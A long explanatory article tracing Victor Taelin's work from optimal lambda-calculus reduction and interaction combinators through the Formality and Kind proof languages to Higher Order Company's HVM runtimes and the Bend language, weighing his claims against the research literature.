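# Victor Taelin: Formality, Kind, Higher Order Company, HVM and Bend

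## The idea Taelin started from: running functional programs without repeated work

Victor Taelin (also Victor Maia) is a Brazilian programmer who builds functional programming languages, proof languages and runtimes (the software that executes compiled programs). He started around 2015 with small experimental evaluators, published one called Absal in 2016, and led work on a proof language, Formality, at the Ethereum Foundation in the late 2010s. He then wrote a parallel runtime, HVM, and founded Higher Order Company to develop it. The company released the language Bend in 2024. Bend 2, a different language under the same name, followed in September 2026. The main source for the early years is *Higher-Order Company*, a history Taelin posted in 2024.

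### Why substitution is expensive

By his account, Taelin was a 21-year-old computer science student in 2015, surveying every programming language he could find for the one that would make him most productive. He settled on functional languages, where a program consists of functions applied to other functions, found them slow, and decided to write his own. That took him to the λ-calculus, the minimal model of computation underneath such languages, which Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s. It has only three kinds of expression: a variable x, a function λx.M with parameter x and body M, and an application M N of one expression to another. Its one computing step, β-reduction, puts the argument in place of the parameter:

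(λx.M) N → M with N in place of every x

On paper this counts as a single step, but a machine has to do the laborious work of copying N, however large, for every extra x in the body and renaming variables so that they don't collide. In (λx.λy.x) y, for example, the y outside the parentheses is a different variable from the y inside. Substituting it without renaming would produce a function that returns its argument instead of one that ignores it.

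Repeated copying can make a term grow exponentially. Accattoli and Dal Lago give a family of terms that starts with u = y x x. Each later term is (λx. t) u, where t is the previous term. The length of the nth term grows in proportion to n, and it reaches its result in n steps, but each additional step roughly doubles the size of the result.

Haskell and similar languages avoid much of this by evaluating an argument at most once and sharing the result wherever it is used. But they don't share work inside a function's body, because they treat a function as finished and compute nothing inside it until it is called. Asperti (2017), in *About the efficient reduction of lambda terms*, shows how much repeated work this can cause, using the Church numeral two = λx.λy.x (x y), which applies a function twice, and the identity function I = λx.x. The expression two I gives λy.I (I y), which counts as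 finished although two calls to I are still pending. Applying two to the result doubles the pending calls, so n rounds leave 2ⁿ of them. Computing inside functions first would avoid this problem but would be inefficient for another term, I (n two) I I, because the evaluator would write out n two, the numeral for 2ⁿ, in full before using it.

### Lamping's rules

Jean-Jacques Lévy worked out in the 1970s what it would mean to avoid all such repetition. In his definition, known as optimal reduction, calls that descend from the same original call run together as one step. Lawall and Mairson (1999), in *Optimal Graph Reduction*, credit John Lamping with the first implementation, around 1990.

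Lamping represented a program as a graph of small nodes joined by wires. A function is a node with wires to its parameter and its body, and an application is a node with wires to its argument and its result. Where a program uses a variable twice, a duplicator node splits the wire. Every node has one principal port, and two nodes react only when their principal ports meet. Three rules do most of the work:

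- When a function meets an application, both nodes vanish. The parameter's wire joins the argument's, and the body's wire joins the result's. This is β-reduction without copying or names, and it takes the same time however large the argument is.
- When a duplicator meets a function, the function node splits in two, one for each user, while the body stays single. One duplicator now sits at the body's output. Another, facing the other way, sits where the parameter enters the body and feeds two values into one wire. Taelin calls this reversed node a superposition.
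- When a duplicator meets its reversed partner, the two cancel and their wires connect straight through.

A duplicator that reaches the output of an application does not copy it, because that output is not the application's principal port. Asperti's central point is that copying a pending application repeats its work, whereas copying a function node is harmless because two different calls are already waiting for it.

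The term (λx.x x)(λy.I y) is small enough to work by hand. Ordinary substitution takes four β-steps:

(λx.x x)(λy.I y) → (λy.I y)(λy.I y) → I (λy.I y) → λy.I y → λy.y

On the graph, with {a b} for a superposition, it goes like this:

1. The outer function meets its application (a β-step). The duplicator for x now faces λy.I y.
2. The duplicator splits λy into λy₁ and λy₂, which share one body, I {y₁ y₂}.
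3. I meets its application (a β-step), once for both functions, and leaves {y₁ y₂}.
4. The duplicator at the body's output meets the superposition. They cancel, and the two functions become λy₁.y₁ and λy₂.y₂.
5. λy₁.y₁ meets its application to λy₂.y₂ (a β-step), and the result is λy₂.y₂.

That makes three β-steps instead of four, but five graph steps in all, so sharing takes more steps than substitution here if every rewrite counts. With k nested calls to I in the body instead of one, substitution takes 2k + 2 steps and the graph takes k + 4. The two are equal at k = 2, and at k = 100 substitution takes 202 steps against the graph's 104. The gain stays below a factor of two because the function is used only twice. In Asperti's family, where copies are themselves copied, the gain grows exponentially.

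### The oracle, and doing without it

A duplicator and a superposition should cancel only if they come from the same act of copying. Otherwise they must pass through each other, each copying the other. Guerrini and Solieri (2017), in *Is the Optimal Implementation Inefficient?*, number these nodes so that two nodes cancel only if their numbers match. This causes problems when a program copies a function that itself contains duplicators, because the duplicators in both copies have the same numbers even though they now belong to different acts of copying.

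Lamping's full algorithm adds nodes called brackets and croissants, which adjust the numbers as the computation runs. This bookkeeping is called the oracle. The rules without it are called the abstract algorithm, which gives wrong answers on some terms.

Elementary affine logic defines a class of terms that never need the adjustment. "Affine" means that a program may use a value at most once ("linear" means exactly once). In this logic, anything used more than once must be explicitly marked as copyable. The logic also gives each part of a term a fixed level of nesting inside copyable material. Reduction never changes these levels, so the numbers can keep their initial values.

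Taelin says that someone pointed him to Lamping's algorithm and that he quickly implemented it in JavaScript as Optlam. It ran so fast on terms that had taken his earlier evaluators a long time that he did not believe it and posted a question on Stack Overflow. His implementation turned out to be correct. In the README of *Optlam.js*, he reports that one such run computed 100¹⁰⁰ mod 31 in 2,579,187 iterations and gave the right answer, 25. The program used Church numerals, which represent a number n as n nested applications, but Optlam never had to write out the 10²⁰⁰ applications that represent 100¹⁰⁰.

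It is a striking demonstration of sharing but a poor way to do arithmetic, since repeated squaring needs fewer than ten multiplications. Taelin acknowledged in the README that he did not know of anything practical that Optlam could do faster than known alternatives.

That October, Taelin opened the repository for Absal, a more polished successor to Optlam (Taelin, 2016, *abstract-algorithm*). According to the Optlam README, Optlam had already left out the oracle and accepted the restriction to elementary affine terms. Taelin's later history contradicts this, saying that he dropped the oracle in Absal in exchange for a speed-up he puts at tenfold. He used Absal to explore how much he could do within the restriction. By his account, he spent months writing every algorithm he could think of as raw λ-terms, and became convinced that the abstract algorithm was enough.

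In Absal's README, *abstract algorithm*, he called the terms that need an oracle "defective" and proposed to ignore them, adding that the remaining terms are still Turing complete, able to express any computation. In the Optlam README he had written that his evaluator could not run a Turing machine that never halts. Terms typable in elementary affine logic always halt, but the abstract algorithm is also correct on many terms outside that logic. He defends excluding the defective terms by pointing out that Rust and Haskell also reject many λ-terms. Rust's compiler rejects a bad program with an error message, so the comparison works only if a type checker runs before the abstract algorithm, which can otherwise return a wrong result without warning.

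### Interaction combinators and superposition

Taelin was bothered by an algorithm that was half elegant and half contrived, and looking into it led him to Yves Lafont's 1997 paper on interaction combinators. Lafont's model has three kinds of node, called constructors, duplicators and erasers. Erasers dispose of unused values. When two nodes of the same kind meet, they cancel. When two nodes of different kinds meet, they pass through each other and copy each other, except that an eraser consumes the other node and multiplies. Each step affects only the two nodes involved, so separate steps can run at the same time or in any order without changing the result.

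In the symmetric variant that Absal used, the function node and the application node are the same constructor in two orientations, and the duplicator and the superposition are likewise one node. β-reduction is then two constructors cancelling each other. Taelin had found the abstract algorithm again, in a model that someone else had arrived at by a different route.

Taelin concluded from this that interaction combinators are the optimal model of computation and that every language, runtime and processor could become less bloated by following them. Lafont proved only that his three nodes can efficiently simulate any other system of the same general type, called interaction nets. His proof does not show that existing processors are wasteful, and Taelin grants that the observation that prompted his conclusion was "not a very technical argument".

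Superposition has proved the more fruitful part. Ordinary functional languages have no equivalent, since it arises only during Lamping's copying. Taelin's *Interaction Calculus* lets programmers write superpositions directly. It is a textual notation for these graphs in which variables are affine and may occur anywhere in a program, even outside the function that introduces them. HigherOrderCO, which built the later runtime *HVM3* (2024) on this notation, writes that superpositions "allow 2 terms to be stored in 1 location".

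To find values that make a logical formula true by brute force, a normal program loops over true and false for each variable and re-evaluates the whole formula every time. A program with superpositions evaluates the formula on {true false}, does the work common to both cases once, and splits only where the cases differ. Taelin reports that this makes such a search asymptotically faster "in certain cases". There is no gain if all the work depends on the choice, because the cases then have no work in common.

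### Did researchers misread the negative results?

Taelin says Lamping's algorithm went unused because it was not fast in practice and because researchers misinterpreted a theorem. By his account, people hoped that a better oracle would make the algorithm optimal in total work, but interest collapsed in 1996 after Asperti, Lawall and Mairson proved that the number of substitutions does not bound the work needed to evaluate a term. Asperti later traced the extra work to copying. Since Lamping's algorithm also minimises copying, Taelin concludes that it is optimal after all.

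The paper Taelin describes is actually two papers. Lawall and Mairson studied how efficient the optimal reducers are in *Optimality and Inefficiency* (1996). Dal Lago and Martini summarise the finding in *An Invariant Cost Model for the Lambda Calculus* (2005), writing that the bottleneck is the bookkeeping, which is the oracle's part of the work.

Asperti and Mairson announced the theorem on substitutions in *Lower bounds on optimal evaluation* and published it in 1998. They considered Lévy's optimal step, which performs a whole family of related β-steps at once, and proved that the time n such steps can take is not bounded by 2ⁿ, 2 to the 2ⁿ, or any other tower of 2s of fixed height with n on top. After a routine rewriting, a simply typed λ-term reaches its final form in a number of optimal steps at most polynomial in its length. Richard Statman had already shown that deciding whether two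 such terms are equal takes more time than any fixed tower allows. Evaluating both terms and comparing the results would decide this, so if a fixed tower bounded the time for n optimal steps, Statman's theorem would be false.

Asperti agrees with Taelin about what this theorem means, writing in 2017 that it shows "*nothing* about the efficiency of optimal reduction". The bound holds for every possible implementation of Lévy's idea, so it cannot show that Lamping's wastes effort. The theorem did rule out measuring a computation's work by counting parallel steps. Frandsen and Sturtivant had proposed this measure, as Accattoli and Dal Lago recount in *(Leftmost-Outermost) Beta Reduction is Invariant, Indeed* (2016), but a single parallel step can contain an astronomical amount of work.

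There is less evidence that a misreading drove people away. Asperti does complain of "a lot of confusion" and of "benighted ostracism" by traditional schools, and a Reddit thread about why nobody talked about optimal implementations prompted his note. But when Asperti and Mairson, who proved the theorem, announced it, they denied that it meant the end of optimal evaluation. In 1999, Lawall and Mairson promised students that they would explain why a result that seemed very negative was not. Asperti also attributes the neglect to functional programmers' very modest use of higher-order functions, which lets their languages get by without optimal sharing.

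Taelin's final step, from "the theorem doesn't condemn Lamping's algorithm" to "Lamping's algorithm is optimal", does not follow. The result he leans on is real. Asperti, Coppola and Martini (2000), in *(Optimal) Duplication is not Elementary Recursive*, proved that the same explosion occurs in the duplication steps of the abstract algorithm, with no oracle present. So the oracle is not the source of that cost. It may still add a cost of its own. Asperti records a conjecture that the bookkeeping adds only a polynomial overhead, and says there is no proof. (He also corrects a detail. Taelin describes the exponential pile-up of oracle nodes as a flaw of Lamping's algorithm, but Asperti says Lamping's original did not have it and blames later implementations by Georges Gonthier.)

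The theoretical results are better for the terms Taelin cares about, which don't need the oracle. In *Light Logics and Optimal Reduction* (2007), Baillot, Coppola and Dal Lago showed that evaluation by the abstract algorithm stays within the complexity class that the logic guarantees. Guerrini and Solieri then proved that the work it does is at most quadratic in the work done by naive reduction. This limits how much sharing can lose, but it doesn't prove that nothing could be faster.

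An optimal reducer in Lévy's sense shares only work with a common origin in the starting term. If two identical calculations arise independently, it performs both, so a program that remembers earlier results may be faster. Taelin later accepted part of this. In the post *Truly Optimal Evaluation with Unordered Superpositions*, he headed one discussion "Optimal Evaluators aren't Optimal" and set out to fix cases where HVM runs quadratically slower than GHC, the standard Haskell compiler. Asperti's survey goes no further than describing the method as optimal in Lévy's sense, with no known counterexample to its efficiency, and Taelin could safely have claimed that much.

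### Practice, and the link to proofs

Taelin's other explanation was poor performance in practice, which he describes more harshly than Asperti does. Both discuss the Bologna Optimal Higher-order Machine (BOHM), a C implementation that Asperti and colleagues wrote in the 1990s and that Taelin names as the main inspiration for HVM. Taelin says it could not outperform conventional evaluators in practice. Asperti reports that it beat both Haskell and Caml Light on pure λ-terms, performed comparably on typical symbolic programs, and ran up to ten times slower than Caml Light on numerical ones. These accounts are compatible if "in practice" means on ordinary programs, which are rarely pure λ-terms. Both agree that memory was a problem, and Asperti calls it the main one. To avoid repeating work, BOHM keeps the unfolded form of every recursive function, so after computing the factorial of 20 it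 holds a version of the function with 20 cases written out.

One practical use for a fast λ-evaluator is checking proofs written as programs. A dependent type is a type that can mention values, such as "list of length n", so it can state a theorem. A function that joins a list of length m to a list of length n might have a type stating that the result has length m + n, and any program of that type that passes the type checker proves the statement. Proof languages such as Lean, Agda and Rocq work this way. Their checkers sometimes have to run programs to compare types, for instance to confirm that "list of length 2 + 2" and "list of length 4" are the same.

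Asperti doubted that optimal reduction would help much even in proof checking. Most comparisons succeed because the two sides are already identical or a few unfoldings apart, so good shortcuts matter more than raw speed. The evaluator is also part of the kernel, the core that users have to trust, and Lamping's graphs need more code than a simple abstract machine. Taelin still built Formality, a proof language, on the oracle-free algorithm.

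## Formality and Kind: proof languages begun at the Ethereum Foundation

Ethereum is a public network whose computers keep a shared ledger and run smart contracts, programs that can hold and pay out money. The Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of the network's development, hired Taelin for the team behind Mist, a desktop browser for applications that run on Ethereum. Early Days of Ethereum's *DEVCON0 self-introduction* also names Victor Maia as a member of that team, which Alex van de Sande led.

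### Moon, and the trouble with Solidity

In November 2017 Taelin and a colleague, Everton Fraga, spoke at Devcon 3, Ethereum's developer conference, in Cancún. Fraga and Maia's *Mist* described Taelin's half of the talk as a "moonshot" towards a more decentralised way of running applications. The project was soon called Moon. It ran in an ordinary web browser with nothing to download, according to CoinDesk's *Hello Moon* (2017), and used its own language where Mist used JavaScript. A user could open an application, edit its code, watch the page change and share the result without touching the original. Mist ended in 2019 over usability and security, according to Early Days of Ethereum's *mist*.

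Taelin says he didn't mind that users blamed Mist for everything that went wrong on the network, but Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, terrified him. People were using it to write supposedly unstoppable programs that held millions of dollars, and bugs kept breaking them. He began studying mathematical proofs as a remedy and lobbied inside the foundation until it let him lead a team to build a proof language. The team's repository dates from 13 July 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

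### What a proof adds to a test

A contract might record each user's balance and have a function for transferring money between users. The function looks up both balances, checks that the sender has enough, and then writes the two new balances. If Alice has 10 and Bob has 5, sending 3 from Alice to Bob leaves 7 and 8, and a test confirms that the total is still 15. But if Alice sends 3 to herself, the function reads 10 twice, writes 7 as the sender's new balance, and then overwrites it with 13 as the recipient's, creating 3 from nothing.

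A tester catches this only by thinking of it. In a proof language the programmer can write the requirement as a type:

for all states s, users a and b, and amounts n: total(transfer(s, a, b, n)) = total(s)

A proof has to cover every case, including the one where a and b are the same user. In that case the new total is total(s) + n, so the statement is false for any n above zero. The checker will reject every attempted proof, and the programmer finds the bug before the contract holds any money.

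In the early README of *Formality*, Taelin promised a tutorial on a theorem much like this one. The tutorial would show how to build a contract in the style of The DAO, an investment fund that an attacker drained in 2016, and prove that its internal balance always equals the sum of its users' balances. He called such a contract provably "unhackable", which is too strong, because a transfer function that sends Alice's money to a stranger also leaves the total unchanged.

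Maia and John Burnham, one of Taelin's collaborators on Formality, wrote a white paper for Moonad, a planned platform for decentralised applications that grew out of Moon. They concede there that a proof can't remove mistakes in the specification, but argue that specifications are often much shorter than programs, so people can audit them more easily. Their own example shows that this auditing is still necessary, because its specification for a sorting function compares the sorted version of a list ys with a different list, xs.

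### Formality's design

Formality had dependent types, so a type could state nearly anything about a program's behaviour. Maia and Burnham illustrate this with a function that fetches the element at position i of an array. Its type requires i to be smaller than the array's length and the result to be the element at that position, so code that reads past the end or returns the wrong element does not compile.

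Such guarantees depend on programs finishing. An endless loop can have any type, including the type of a false theorem, because it never has to produce a value. Taelin first planned to translate Formality into Cedille-core, a very small existing type theory, and use that to check termination and consistency (that no false statement has a proof). By version 0.1.11, the language itself also restricted recursion. According to that version's README, a function could repeat itself only through the keyword "fold", which applies the same logic to a structurally smaller piece of the data.

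The more unusual restriction concerned copying. In *Why Formality-Core*, a wiki page he last edited in May 2019, Taelin describes a low-level version of the language with affine functions. To use a value more than once, the programmer puts it in a box and opens the box with the command "dup", subject to rules about where the copies may go. These rules come from elementary affine logic, and they bought him several things:

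- The runtime could use Lamping's abstract algorithm without the oracle and still get right answers.
- Every program halted. The standard endless loop, (λx.x x)(λx.x x), needs its parameter twice. Boxing the parameter doesn't rescue it, because the contents of a box sit one level below the code that copies them, and a term therefore can't pass itself a complete copy of itself.
- A value with a single user can be freed as soon as that user is done with it, so the language could in principle do without a garbage collector, the part of a runtime that searches for unused memory.

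Taelin compared this to Rust, which also restricts how programs reuse values but relaxes the restriction with an elaborate borrowing system. Formality programmers would copy values instead, and the runtime would make the copies lazily and piece by piece, often with no overhead. This still put a considerable burden on the programmer, as Taelin's sample program on that page, which adds up a range of numbers in parallel, contains seven "dup" commands.

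Formality programs must halt, but servers and browsers are supposed to run indefinitely. Maia and Burnham suggest writing one step of such a program in Formality and letting the surrounding system repeat it, or fixing a maximum number of steps in advance. The halting requirement hardly restricts contracts, because Ethereum already charges a fee, called gas, for every operation and stops any contract that runs out of it.

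Gas was also why speed mattered so much. Contracts run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), and Taelin says that an earlier attempt to bring Idris, another dependently typed language, to the EVM had proved far too expensive. In the early README he listed compilation to the EVM and to graphics processors (GPUs) among Formality's features, but the "To do" list on the same page included EVM compilation, a complete GPU evaluator, the translation to Cedille and even the elementary affine checks. *Introducing Formality*, which Taelin presented with Leonardo Souza at Devcon 4 in 2018, proposed another way to cut gas costs, a new virtual machine called the FVM that would run functional programs with the abstract algorithm.

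### FM-Net

Formality's runtime, FM-Net, extended Lafont's interaction combinators with machine numbers. Maia and Burnham describe six kinds of node. Four deal with numbers, arithmetic and if-then-else, and one is the eraser. The sixth, CON, does everything else, and its role depends on an integer label. Label 0 marks functions and applications, label 1 pairs, and labels from 2 upwards duplicators. Two CON nodes cancel if their labels match and copy each other if they don't.

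The compiler labels each duplicator with the number of boxes around it plus two. Formality's rules ensure that whatever a duplicator copies contains only duplicators with higher labels, so none of them can cancel it by mistake.

Maia and Burnham give two ways to run such a graph. The strict evaluator collects every pair of nodes that are ready to react, rewrites them all, and repeats until none are left. The rewrites can happen in parallel, but two neighbouring pairs may try to update the same wire. To prevent conflicts, the evaluator first turns each rewritten node into a forwarding address, then makes a second pass to follow the addresses and reconnect the wires. The lazy evaluator works back from the program's output and computes only what the output needs. Given a function that returns the second of two arguments, it never computes the first, however long that would take.

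No single Formality evaluator was lazy, massively parallel and free of garbage collection, although the white paper elsewhere advertises the language as all three. The lazy evaluator ignores eraser nodes, so it needs a garbage collector, and the paper calls it "inherently sequential" apart from one opportunity to split the work.

In the 0.1.11 README, Taelin reported flipping every bit in a list of 100 bits a billion times in 0.03 seconds, and wrote that Formality was often faster than Haskell's GHC. The bit-flipping test, like the modular arithmetic he had run on Optlam, is a best case for sharing, because the evaluator can combine the flips instead of performing them one at a time. Ordinary programs offer few chances to do this. In his later history, he writes that FM-Net, by then in C and as optimised as he could make it, was "still not so fast in practice" and that Haskell remained much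 faster. He gives no measurements, but says the result made him wonder whether he had been wrong about the whole approach.

### The grant and his departure

The foundation continued to fund Formality in 2019 through a grant. The Ethereum Foundation's *Ecosystem Support Program* (2020) lists an award under the name "Moon" for Formality runtimes for the EVM and WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code, as well as libraries, documentation and tutorials. The entry gives no amount, but the fourteen grants in its category totaled $1,322,000. At Devcon 5 in 2019, Burnham's *Grantee Exposé Lightning Talk 1* presented Formality as a language for verified software at every level, from hardware drivers to contracts, and stressed that small amounts of contract code often control large sums.

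Taelin probably left the foundation around 2019, though he does not give an exact date. He writes that he converted most of his salary into ether, Ethereum's currency, and that its rise let him retire at 25. He was 21 in about 2015. The grant fits this date, because the foundation's list excludes money for its own teams. Formality had therefore probably become an outside project by then. He describes the next few years as a time of making and playing games, but he kept working on the proof language, even though he had given up on the fast runtime.

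### From Formality to Kind

That language was called Kind by early 2021. On 6 March 2021, Sam Kuhn wrote in a category theory forum that it had been "recently renamed" from Formality and that Victor Maia was its main author. Kuhn was replying to Piedeleu (2021), who had asked in the thread *self-types* what self types could mean mathematically.

Formality already had self types, which Taelin credits to the computer scientist Aaron Stump. They address the problem that most proof languages have a large built-in system for defining data types such as lists and numbers, and users have to trust all of it. The λ-calculus can represent data with functions alone. True is a function that takes two arguments and returns the first, and false returns the second, so a boolean can act as an if-then-else. But with ordinary dependent types, nobody can use these functions to prove a statement about all booleans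 by checking true and false in turn.

Kuhn quotes Taelin's explanation of the way out. If f is an ordinary function from A to B, then f a has type B. With a dependent function, the type of f a can mention the argument a. With a self type, it can also mention f. The type of a boolean b can therefore say:

for every property P of booleans: given a proof of P(true) and a proof of P(false), b returns a proof of P(b)

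The definition of true passes this check because it returns its first argument, a proof of P(true), and b here is true. The same goes for false and the second argument. To prove that negating b twice gives back b, we can let P(x) be the statement not(not(x)) = x. Both P(true) and P(false) hold by direct calculation, and applying b to those two proofs gives a proof of P(b). Since applying b selects the right proof, the language needs no extra rule for case analysis. Numbers, lists and lists of known length work in a similar way, which helped keep Kind's core small. According to Kind's README, two complete implementations of the core each take fewer than 1,000 lines.

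Mike Shulman, a mathematician who works on type theory, objected in the same thread that the idea makes little sense in category theory, where one has to know a function's output type before one can talk about the function. That is an obstacle to giving self types a standard mathematical model, but it doesn't show that they make false statements provable. Maia and Burnham had written only that Formality's approach to termination was "conjectured" to make such features safe.

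Kind kept Formality's self types but dropped its restrictions on copying and recursion. The quicksort in Kind's README uses the tail of a list twice without a box, and calls itself on two filtered lists without showing that they are shorter. Formality's rules on copying and on "fold" would have forbidden both. Dropping these rules made Kind much more pleasant to write. It also made sense given Kind's listed compilation targets, JavaScript and Scheme, which have garbage collectors and evaluate functions correctly without an affine rule. But a checker that allows unrestricted recursion will accept a function that only calls itself as a "proof" of any statement. The README compares theorems to unit tests that cover infinitely many cases, but with unrestricted recursion that holds only if the proof terminates.

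This risk may be tolerable for people checking their own code, since circular proofs rarely happen by accident. It is a bigger problem for smart contracts, where a stranger may have written the proof and stands to gain from a false one. Kind's developers had not yet added contract deployment, and the README has only the word "Soon." under the heading "Deploy Smart-Contracts".

### What Lean users made of it

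In April 2024, Inoue (2024) pointed the Lean community to Kind in *Kind lang* and shared benchmarks in which it beat Lean 4. By then, Kind ran on Taelin's newer runtime, HVM. Kim Morrison noticed that the last commit was seven months old and wanted to see whether the slow Lean code could have been written better. Henrik Böving replied that Lean was slow mostly where its kernel had to evaluate large expressions, and that the ordinary programs ran fast. Mario Carneiro, who was planning to rewrite Lean's kernel evaluator, thought Kind might be worth studying for ideas.

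Sofia Rodrigues, who had written that version of Kind's compiler, gave the harshest assessment. She thought it was fast because it implemented nothing useful for a theorem prover, and added that "you can reach unsoundness easily", meaning that a user could get it to accept a false proof.

Taelin replied under the name Victor Maia. He agreed that Kind's speed was "raw horsepower" from HVM, and that evaluating types is only a small part of checking them. Asperti's doubt about optimal reduction in proof checkers was similar. Taelin wrote that Kind was a general-purpose language that could also prove theorems, and no substitute for Lean, whose performance had surpassed his expectations. He corrected Rodrigues about the design of the coming rewrite, Kind2, but did not dispute her verdict on the version she had built. He promised that Kind2 "will be consistent" because it would accept only terms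 typable in elementary affine logic. This would restore the restriction that Kind had dropped, and the guarantee that programs halt.

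## HVM, Higher Order Company and the 2024 launch of Bend

After FM-Net, Taelin returned to runtimes because of an idea about memory, which he writes came to him at random one day and "should probably have been obvious". He stopped everything else, locked himself in a room for a few days and wrote HVM, the Higher-order Virtual Machine, in Rust. This first version, HVM1, dates from 2022.

### Why HVM1 was faster

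A function node takes four 64-bit words, or 256 bits, if memory holds a pointer for each of its three wires and a label for the kind of node. Taelin noticed that nodes take less memory when stored as terms of the Interaction Calculus, his textual notation for these graphs. In a term, a function sits inside the expression that uses it, so memory can hold a pointer from that expression to the function and none in the other direction. He also moved the label from the node to the pointer that leads to it, which left two words, or 128 bits.

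Two more optimizations followed almost immediately. Taelin had been copying a program's named functions with duplicator nodes, which copy a function one node at a time. HVM1 instead copies the whole definition in one block when the program calls it. It also has native constructors, so it stores a list or a boolean as a labelled record instead of encoding it as a function, and jumps straight to the right case, as compiled Haskell does.

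In Taelin's first benchmarks, HVM1 ran some real-world algorithms at about 30% of the speed of GHC. Earlier attempts had been slower by orders of magnitude, so he took this as a sign that he finally had the right architecture. In the README *Higher-order Virtual Machine (HVM)*, he wrote that single-threaded HVM1 ranged from 50% faster than GHC to three times slower, and was even slower when the Haskell code used loops or mutable arrays, which HVM1 lacked.

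HVM1 still had the advantages of optimal reduction. The README of version 1.0.0, *High-order Virtual Machine (HVM)*, advertises that it can apply any "fusible" function 2ⁿ times in linear time. A function is fusible if two applications in a row simplify to something no bigger than one. Negation is an example when booleans are functions that pick one of two arguments, because it only has to swap the arguments:

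not = λb.λt.λf. b f t

Applying it twice swaps them back:

λb. not (not b) → λb.λt.λf. b t f

The result is as small as the original, and composing it with itself gives the same term again. Each doubling so takes about the same amount of work, and 30 doublings have the same effect as roughly a billion negations, whereas GHC would make all billion calls. Adding 1 to a machine number doesn't fuse this way, since two additions in a row remain two additions.

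Taelin argued in the README that this helps ordinary programs too. GHC has a built-in rule for merging two passes over a list into one, but it works only when both functions are known at compile time. HVM1 could merge functions chosen only at runtime.

He then added a few annotations for parallelism, and HVM1 used all eight cores of his computer. A radix sort that was slower than GHC on one thread ran 2.5 times faster than GHC on eight. A bubble sort gained nothing from extra cores, because each of its steps depends on the one before. Taelin says the parallel version beat GHC in some real benchmarks but had major bugs that he could not fix.

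### Kindelia, and then a company

Taelin needed money, and he felt that nobody else would continue this work if he stopped. He considered research grants but distrusted the economics of academia. His second plan was Kindelia, a rival to Ethereum that would run contracts on HVM instead of the EVM. It would process more transactions and could run proof languages directly, which would make contracts safer. He was "fairly sure" that its token would become one of the ten most valuable cryptocurrencies, and the rise in its price would pay for research on HVM.

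He and his collaborators spent a few months on the idea before he rejected it as a way to raise money. The plan required the founders to own a large share of the tokens from the start, and Taelin wanted a network as fair as Bitcoin, with no such owner. (He kept Kindelia itself on the list of things to release later.)

The remaining option was an ordinary business, Higher Order Company (HOC), which would develop HVM, build profitable products on private parts of the work, and give other parts away. Taelin gives no founding date, but the company probably dates from 2022 or 2023, because he wrote in HVM1's README, after less than three months of direct work on the runtime, that he was raising funds for a team of engineers.

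The slides for investors presented interaction combinators as a basic technology that might one day lead to valuable products but was still too immature to build any on. HOC would first make HVM's parallelism correct and then choose between Kindelia, the proof language Kind, and Bend. Taelin assumed, and half hoped, that nobody would accept this. After about a week of meetings, he had a $5 million seed round from investors he does not name. One then withdrew, reducing the round to $4 million.

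By mid-2024, he judged that the company had spent much of this money badly. Neither he nor his friends had much experience of running a business, and they paid a lot for professionals who produced little. He mostly blames the company for not giving those professionals the right conditions. A few people did most of the work that succeeded. HOC had used about 60% of the funds and had about two years of runway left. Those figures imply that it had about $1.6 million left and was spending around $800,000 a year, which pays for only a small team.

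### How HVM2 keeps thousands of threads apart

HOC had mainly promised investors correct parallelism, and it built HVM2 to deliver that. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they corrupt the program if two of them change the same wire without synchronization.

In *HVM2*, Taelin explains that most of each step involves only one thread, which takes a pair of nodes that are ready to react and that no other thread touches. Only the wires leading out of the pair can involve another thread. Each wire has a name that occurs exactly twice, once for each end, and a shared table has one slot per name. To connect a wire to something, a thread swaps the new value into the slot and gets the old one back, in a single operation that no other thread can interrupt. If the slot was empty, the thread moves on. If it held a value, another thread has already dealt with the other end, so the thread clears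 the slot and connects the two values to each other.

Suppose that wire a already holds 42. Thread 1 has to connect a to d, while thread 2 has to connect d to e, so e should end up holding 42. If thread 2 goes first:

1. Thread 2 puts e in slot d. The slot was empty, so thread 2 is finished.
2. Thread 1 puts d in slot a and gets 42 back. It clears a and must now connect d to 42.
3. Thread 1 puts 42 in slot d and gets e back. It clears d and puts 42 in slot e.

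No thread has to wait for another. Taelin works through two more orders: one gives the same table, and the other leaves a chain in which e leads to d, d to a, and a to 42. The chain temporarily takes more memory but means the same thing. He writes that it is easy to see that every other order also works, but gives no proof.

The threads also need enough work. On an ordinary processor, an idle thread steals the oldest waiting pair from a neighbour, which is likely to lead to the most further work. Sharing work is harder on GPUs because their threads run in groups that execute the same instruction together, so threads working on different functions have to take turns. HOC's first scheme often put different functions in the same group. Sharing only the pairs that came from branching recursive calls made neighbouring threads likely to run the same function, and this change alone took a sorting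 program from 1,300 million interactions per second to 12,000 million. In another test, keeping new nodes in the GPU's small, fast local memory raised the rate from about 13,000 million to 54,000 million.

Taelin reports 400 million interactions per second on one thread of an Apple M3 Max, 5.2 billion on 16 threads, and 74 billion on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 running 32,768 threads. He calls this a "near-ideal" speedup. The 16-thread result supports that, since it is 13 times the single-thread rate. The GPU result is 185 times the single-thread rate, but that ratio is hard to interpret because a GPU thread is far weaker than a processor thread. A reader of the Linux news site LWN pointed out in *Comments on "Two new graph-based functional programming languages"* (2025) that a proper test would compare one GPU core with many.

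HOC's *Higher-order Virtual Machine 2 (HVM2)* describes the new runtime as simpler, faster and "more correct" than HVM1. HVM1 was lazy, so a program could build an infinite list and read only the start of it. HVM2 carries out every available reaction, so it would never finish such a list. HVM2 also dropped HVM1's native constructors, so data had to be encoded as functions again, which Taelin estimates takes two to five times as much memory.

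Neither version runs the whole λ-calculus. In his history, Taelin lists running "the full λ-calculus on GPUs" among HOC's milestones, but in the HVM2 paper he gives a very short term that HVM2 evaluates incorrectly, the Church numeral two applied to itself, which should produce four. Lamping's oracle would fix this, but Taelin again left it out for speed.

### Bend

HVM2 programs are lists of wires that few people could read. Bend, the language HOC built on top of HVM2, looks like Python. Its README, *Bend*, promises, "Everything that can run in parallel, will run in parallel." The programmer doesn't start threads or set locks but must write a program whose parts don't wait for each other.

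A loop that adds up numbers fails this test, because each addition needs the previous total. The guide in *bend-lang 0.2.6* splits the job in two instead, then splits each half again. As an ordinary recursive function, its program looks like this:

```
def total(depth, i):
  if depth == 0:
    return i
  else:
    return total(depth-1, i*2) + total(depth-1, i*2+1)

def main():
  return total(28, 0)
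```

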